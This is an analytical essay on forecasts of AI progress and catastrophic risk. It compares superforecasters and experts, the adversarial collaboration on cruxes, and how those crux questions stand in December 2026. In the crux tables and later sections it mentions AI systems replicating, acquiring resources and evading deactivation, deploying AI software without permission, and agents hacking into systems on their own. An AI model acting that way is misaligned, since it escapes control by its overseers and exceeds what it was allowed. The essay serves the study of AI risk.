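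The inference to extinction fails at the fourth step. All these questions concern what AI can do, and someone can be badly wrong about that while being right about whether it will kill people. According to answers given after the tournament, a typical superforecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise their risk estimate only from 0.225% to about 1%, half of the typical expert's estimate without that certainty.

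The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. This is unsurprising, because the people most and least concerned about AI had given similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect the same things in the next few years, what happens in those years can't show which group is right about the end of the century.

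*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that skill at forecasting AI capabilities carries over to forecasting AI's dangers. It reviews Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that the scenario's technical forecasts held up while most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Whether people would lose control of very capable AI depends a good deal on how governments and companies behave, so even an excellent record of forecasting benchmark results is weak evidence that someone can forecast loss of control.

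A reader can fairly conclude that the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of AI progress deserve less weight than the experts', and that both groups underestimated the pace. Anyone who put extinction risk near zero because superforecasters doubted that AI would get far now has reason to revise that estimate. But the scores don't test the superforecasters' argument that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. Many teams in the tournament made this argument, pointing out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down.

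The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One, also about capability, is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favor. If he hasn't, it will be only 99 to 91 in the superforecasters' favor, which is very weak evidence.

AI systems may soon do much of this forecasting. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. He thinks researchers still need to learn how that performance declines on other kinds of questions, including conditional ones.

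### A panel that answers the same questions again

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public about once a month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise, though such surveys can still suffer from framing effects and anchoring.

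The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. About three quarters of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than a point.

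Superforecasters now have slightly shorter timelines than experts, a reversal of the earlier order. The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming that most panelists agree before 2100 that such a system exists, the median superforecaster expects this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, two years before the experts do.

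Those AGI dates are easy to misquote because they are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which both groups gave an 80% chance. For the experts, a quarter of that 80% falls after 2065, so they think AGI becomes more likely than not around 2058.

Even these shortened forecasts may be too slow. In late April, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

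Experts and superforecasters clearly disagreed in 2022 about how fast AI would advance, but that disagreement has nearly disappeared. The two studies had different participants and asked different questions, which may explain part of the change.

### Asking about catastrophe again

The panel does not appear to have asked about extinction. Its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, came closest, with a question about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The participants answered it for two imagined worlds. In one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

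| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even when assuming rapid progress, these experts gave a lower figure for 2100 than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption. The most likely reason is that they are different experts, drawn from more fields. In another survey, from February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit of leading thinkers on existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That question covers more outcomes, but most of the respondents had also chosen to work on the danger. An expert estimate of the risk is therefore close to meaningless unless readers know which experts gave it.

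The superforecasters on the panel gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. In written explanations of their forecasts for the larger catastrophe, forecasters disagreed about whether harm would ever reach that scale, and some expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules. Carlsmith and Soares had already disagreed in the same way about warning shots.

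The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, was about benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. That difference matches the version of the break-even calculation in which AI adds ten years of life instead of ending death.

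### A percentage that was not a probability

The panel's best-known early result, that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, was wrong as first reported. The error matters to anyone who relies on such surveys.

The participants read three descriptions of the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for reality when that date came. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid description, which the institute presented as the probability of rapid progress.

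A critic on an online forum pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might think there is a 23% chance that AI progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone chooses it, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23% if the second expert reported the average of the two possibilities. A share of votes equals a probability only if the respondent expects the panel to be unanimous and reports an average in this way.

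The institute accepted the point and now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid description. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which either happens or doesn't.

The critic also objected that the slow description was already very ambitious and that respondents could not choose anything slower. In that description, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. A co-author of the report replied that "best match" lets people choose it even if they expect less, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached this level. The complaint is somewhat weaker now, because AI in the slow description rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems,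 and the proofs of autumn 2026 went well beyond that in mathematics. But the catastrophe figures above depend on the same kind of scenario, so two people who imagine different worlds when they read "rapid progress" may give different probabilities without disagreeing about the danger.

### What faster AI research would lead to

The tournament had not separated the question of whether AI would greatly speed up its own development from the question of how that would affect the world. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about each separately in a pilot survey of only eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters.

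The first question was about effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods used to build a model. Effective compute quadruples if a model is built with twice the computing power and with methods that need half as much of it for the same performance. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times as fast.

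| Chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no further assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

One piece of evidence would therefore remove most of the disagreement, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. Success at day-long research tasks would not have the same effect, because many participants already expected it by 2027. When asked to suppose a consensus among experts that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this is below the threefold mark and concerns only one company.

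The two groups disagreed far more about the second step. Participants estimated the chances of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when supposing a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. In their explanations, the experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

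METR warns that these figures are only suggestive. Participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one person in groups this small could change a median greatly. But the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises diverged from him at a similar point. Some of the same people may have taken part in both studies, so the second result adds less support than one from a separate group would.

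## What happened when the two sides searched together for decisive questions

Participants in the 2022 tournament ended about as divided as they began, so its organizers tried a narrower project. In April and May 2023, they gave 11 skeptics and 11 worriers eight weeks to discuss a single disagreement and search for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds about AI. In this format, called adversarial collaboration, opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence would persuade each of them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in 2025.

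### Eight weeks of argument

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worriers were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median worrier 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each met an opponent on a video call, tried to summarize that person's view, and looked for cruxes.

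The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant any of these:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.
- The human population stays below one million for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.

World output is now around a hundred times that threshold. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. This definition, like the tournament's, leaves out a world where people survive under permanent machine rule.

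| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range before | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six worriers lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the skeptics' arguments explain little of this. Three of the six credited governments and the public, who were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another went from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI was more likely to take over without wiping people out. The definition left out that outcome, so this person may have been just as afraid as before. Only one mentioned the kind of evidence a debate might turn up. This person found early humans' record of driving other human species extinct less bleak than expected.

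Opponents in other fields also rarely win each other over. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. At least some of those scholars had new experimental results to react to, but nobody can yet have such results about the year 2100.

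### Measuring how much a question would tell one person

A good crux for one person has a high value of information. To calculate it, the researchers asked each participant for three numbers: the probability *p* of catastrophe, the probability *c* that the answer to the crux question would be yes, and the probability *p*₁ of catastrophe if it was yes. The probability *p*₀ of catastrophe if the answer was no then follows, because today's estimate has to be the weighted average of the two possible later ones:

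*p* = *c* × *p*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *p*₀

The next step is to measure how uncertain the person is. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

The value of information is the amount by which the person expects the answer to reduce this uncertainty:

value of information = *H*(*p*) − [*c* × *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) × *H*(*p*₀)]

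Learning whether the catastrophe happens would remove all the uncertainty, so dividing by *H*(*p*) gives the question's value as a share of the value of knowing the outcome.

A worrier who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% might find a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The worrier's uncertainty, measured with base-10 logarithms, is 0.2442 now and would average 0.2315 after the answer, so the question is worth about 5.2% as much as learning the outcome. A skeptic at 1% might find a question, also with a 20% chance of a yes, that would move the estimate to 3.37% on a yes or 0.41% on a no. That question is worth about 9.3% as much as learning the outcome.

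Rosenberg and colleagues write the formula differently, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The two versions are algebraically equivalent whenever today's estimate is the weighted average of the later ones. The entropy formula also reproduces the 2.08% that the researchers give for another of their examples. They constructed the worrier and the skeptic to illustrate the median participant's best question, which was worth 5.29% to the worriers and 9.53% to the skeptics. Rounding probably explains the small differences.

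The percentages can mislead because the skeptic has much less uncertainty to remove. In absolute terms, the worrier's question is worth more than five times as much as the skeptic's. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also cannot consistently expect to change their estimate much. They can assign at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 1%, since a higher chance would imply an estimate above 0.1% today.

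### The best question they shared

Two people also need to know whether an answer would bring them closer together. The value of discrimination measures this. If their probabilities of catastrophe are *p* and *q*, their disagreement is

*D* = (*p* − *q*) × log{[*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [*q*/(1 − *q*)]}

and the value of discrimination is *D* today minus the *D* they can expect once they know the answer. A negative value means that they should expect to end up further apart. Since the two people usually disagree about how likely a yes is, the researchers combined their estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

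The best shared question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated "in the wild." Of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one worrier, 49 would expect this question to reduce their disagreement more than any other.

The researchers illustrate it with a typical pair they call Blake and Yael. Blake gave a 15% chance of a yes, and Yael gave 31.5%.

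| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (worrier) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined chance of a yes is 22.17%. By the formula, their disagreement should fall by 5.35%, from 0.493 to 0.466. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap would narrow from 22.7 points to 21.48, which matches a 5.35% reduction. Averaging the two later gaps directly gives 21.67 points, a fall of about 4.5%. By either calculation, the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would narrow a gap of about 23 points by about one point.

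Even that point of narrowing depends on whose forecast one uses. With Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, and with Blake's 15% it is 20.9. Nobody can consistently expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. So if two people agree on the chance of a yes, and neither answer would reverse which of them is more worried, the expected gap in points cannot change. All the expected narrowing here comes from Blake and Yael's different predictions of what METR will find.

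A yes would also push Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Across the groups, a yes would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1% and leave the median worrier's at 25%. Some worriers would be reassured, since a yes would show that evaluators had caught the danger in time. The question would bring the sides together mostly if the answer were no, which would lower the median worrier's estimate to 22.8%.

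### Four explanations for the disagreement

The researchers tested four possible reasons for the disagreement: the two sides had not engaged with each other properly, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had different worldviews.

The evidence counts against poor engagement as the explanation for the disagreement. After the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. For example, both groups' leading arguments included the difficulty of killing everyone for low risk and the difficulty of alignment for high risk. Most participants in each group were satisfied with the other group, though three worriers and one skeptic were not. Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can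 list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

The skeptics were much more likely than the worriers to say that the need for caution about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones, was a strong argument for concern. The worriers had mainly argued that the danger was likely, which is a question of fact rather than of how cautious to be.

Different expectations for 2030 explained little of the disagreement between worriers and skeptics. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into 36 questions with a 2030 deadline. Worriers would learn most from questions about alignment, and skeptics from questions about lethal technologies and about AI that actually seeks power. The median member of each group would learn nothing from six of the questions, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4%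 a year and whether the government would require testing before AI systems are released. However, nobody forecast how their views would change if several surprising things happened together, so the questions could explain more of the disagreement as a set than any one does alone.

A question with a 2070 deadline split the two sides more clearly. Every worrier gave at least a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before then, and no skeptic gave more than 11.2%. But participants disagreed about whether such growth would make catastrophe more likely (ten participants), make it less likely (eight) or make no difference (four). Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

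### Slower and less deadly disasters

The two sides' different expectations about the long run explained more of their disagreement. The researchers asked about a wider set of harms: AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population, or a world in which people rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

| Median forecast | Worriers | Skeptics | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
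| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Any of the wider harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

The groups came closest to agreeing about the danger in the bottom row. Including more kinds of harm brings their estimates much closer as a ratio but widens the gap in percentage points. Extending the deadline brings them closer on both measures, because worriers expect most of the danger before 2100, while skeptics spread it over the whole millennium. The thousand-year figures are very rough, though, since nobody has a record of forecasting so far ahead. The skeptics' medians for the three periods within the millennium also add up to about 40%, not 30%, although medians do not have to add up.

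The groups agreed that AI would become very capable. The median worrier gave an 88% chance that it would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 90%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The worriers' median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics said never.

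Skeptics expected centuries to pass between AI that can do nearly all mental work and AI that runs the world. They argued that a few important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might decide not to use the AI they had built. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median worrier. The skeptics' position is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that greater capability does not automatically bring greater power.

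Many skeptics regarded their own low forecasts as worryingly high, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The researchers did not ask everyone how much risk would be acceptable, so nobody knows how many of the skeptics felt this way.

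### Whose reasoning counts

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades. Worriers thought it was the claim that people would survive alongside something much smarter than themselves, because the arrival of humans had wiped out many other large animals.

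The argument between Soares and Carlsmith over multi-step forecasts also came up here. A worrier using the alias Teshi called the skeptics' habit of listing what must go wrong "default-success" and the worriers' habit of listing what must go right "default-failure".

The clearest sign of distrust was that each group's most valuable crux for 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. For the worriers, this was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Christiano, would say their estimate of the risk had halved. To the median worrier, the answer was worth 2.43% as much as knowing the outcome, and to the median skeptic it was worth nothing. For the skeptics, the question was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median estimate to at least 5%, which was worth 1.15% to the median skeptic and 0.43% to the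 median worrier.

The researchers think participants treated a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared, so their answers need not reflect tribal loyalty. But this makes questions about whether trusted people will change their minds poor at settling disputes. For the typical pair, the question about alignment researchers would increase disagreement by about 10%.

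Sorted by the questions of stasis theory, the findings look like this:

| Question | Kind | Position of the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100? | Fact | Agreed: probably |
| How soon afterwards would it displace people as the main force in the world? | Fact | Disputed by about 400 years |
| Will AI deliberately cause human extinction by 2100? | Fact | Disputed: medians of 12% and 0.02% |
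| Is a takeover that leaves people alive an existential catastrophe? | Definition | Excluded by the study's wording |
| Is a 1% risk acceptable? | Quality | Several skeptics joined the worriers in saying no |
| What should governments do? | Policy | Discussed mainly as something to forecast |
| Can a chain of theoretical arguments support a high forecast? | Jurisdiction | Disputed |

The last row is partly a question of fact, since skeptics distrust such arguments because they think similar ones have usually failed.

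### The 2030 questions in December 2026

Only one of the questions has clearly moved to a yes. It was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, appeared in November 2026. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would still have to judge that AI had found the key pieces for the yes to be formal.

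The skeptics had thought this twice as likely as the worriers did. The median worrier expected to put the risk at 20% after a yes and about 24% after a no, and the median skeptic at 0.12% and 0.10%. The question was therefore almost useless as a crux, even though a yes would be one of the greatest mathematical achievements in history. But participants spent only about ten minutes on it and may not have imagined a yes as early as 2026.

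The table covers some of the others. The percentages are the median chances of a yes that each group gave in 2023.

| Question | Worriers | Skeptics | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation? | 25% | 1% | Open. The year's break-ins do not establish all three abilities. |
| Will the computing power needed for the best performance in a major field of AI fall a hundredfold within a month? | 15% | 2% | Open, and far from the usual pace |
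| Will AI, unasked, write AI software that is better at writing AI software, and deploy it without permission? | 10% | 2% | Open. AI writes much of the leading companies' code, but at their request. |
| Will a developer try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power? | 30% | 5% | Partly met: hacking by an AI acting on its own counts as seeking power |
| Will three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates? | 20% | 3% | Open. Neither Soares nor Christiano sounds less worried. |
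| Will AI kill over 10,000 people or do over $10 billion of damage within three days? | 17% | 3% | The year's break-ins came nowhere near this |
| Will an enforced international agreement pause AI research for six months? | 5% | 3% | Not met. Anthropic's delay involved one company and six weeks. |
| Will AI forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters? | 33% | 19% | Moving towards yes, but the test is set for 2030 |

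Several events of 2026 resemble what the questions describe but don't meet their criteria. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes a company holding back a model that had done badly in alignment tests, which is not the same as disabling or destroying it. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, but one of the skeptics' best cruxes required both countries to join an intergovernmental organization that promotes safety standards and has a budget of at least $20 million. Another question required a robot to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions. The humanoid robot in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) picks and packs car parts, which is a simpler job.

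The question about a hundredfold fall in computing power ranked second at bringing the typical pair's views closer together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement takes about two and a half years, not one month.

The METR question matters most and is the hardest to grade. The access that OpenAI's agents gained in their break-in is some evidence that AI can acquire resources, but they never copied themselves out of the company's systems. "Avoid being deactivated" is also vague. It could mean keeping a spare copy running on a rented computer, or resisting the owners of a secure data center from inside it. An evaluator could reasonably say yes to the easy version years before the hard one becomes possible.

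### Objections to the study

Each group had only 11 people, so the researchers repeatedly drew new groups at random from the original participants to check how much the rankings depended on who took part. The worriers' top few questions stayed near the top, but the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely due to chance.

Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and all the worriers were domain experts, so some of the apparent difference between skeptics and worriers may be a difference between generalists and specialists. The worriers were also not a random sample of worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which worked to reduce risks from AI, recommended participants, and the organization's researchers would decide what counted as a catastrophe caused by AI.

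The unequal effort weakens the findings less than it seems to. Skeptics put in more than twice as many hours as the worriers, read a series of essays on the case for concern, and had question sessions with experts on AI risk. If ignorance of that case explained their low forecasts, those forecasts should have risen further than from 0.10% to 0.12%. There is more doubt about whether ignorance of the skeptics' case explained the worriers' forecasts, because the worriers had less time to absorb it.

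A more serious weakness is that people may not know what would change their minds. The researchers twice asked worriers how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI caused a pair of escalating disasters. The median answer was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. After about an hour, it was 17%, below the group's original estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Worriers also often predicted that new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet three of them became less worried during the project because politicians and the public were paying attention.

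Participants' estimates of the main risk changed during the project. The published data, in Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, record different starting estimates for the same person on different cruxes. For example, Yael started at 22.9% when considering the METR crux but at 17.5% when considering the robots crux. The rankings of the cruxes may therefore partly reflect when people answered them.

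Readers have disputed the wording as well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the focus on extinction was misleading, because they considered extremely bad outcomes from AI perhaps five times as likely as extinction. The commenter also asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that truly served their interests, or if people gradually turned themselves into machines. Two participants who answered that question differently could picture the same future and still give dates for displacement that were centuries apart.

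The cruxes have a similar problem. When two people are asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worrier may picture a machine defying governments, while a skeptic pictures a technicality in a laboratory test. Their conditional forecasts would then differ even if they would react the same way to the same real event. The researchers could now test this by asking the same 22 people whether the Riemann proof and the break-ins of 2026 changed their estimates, and comparing the answers with their 2023 predictions.
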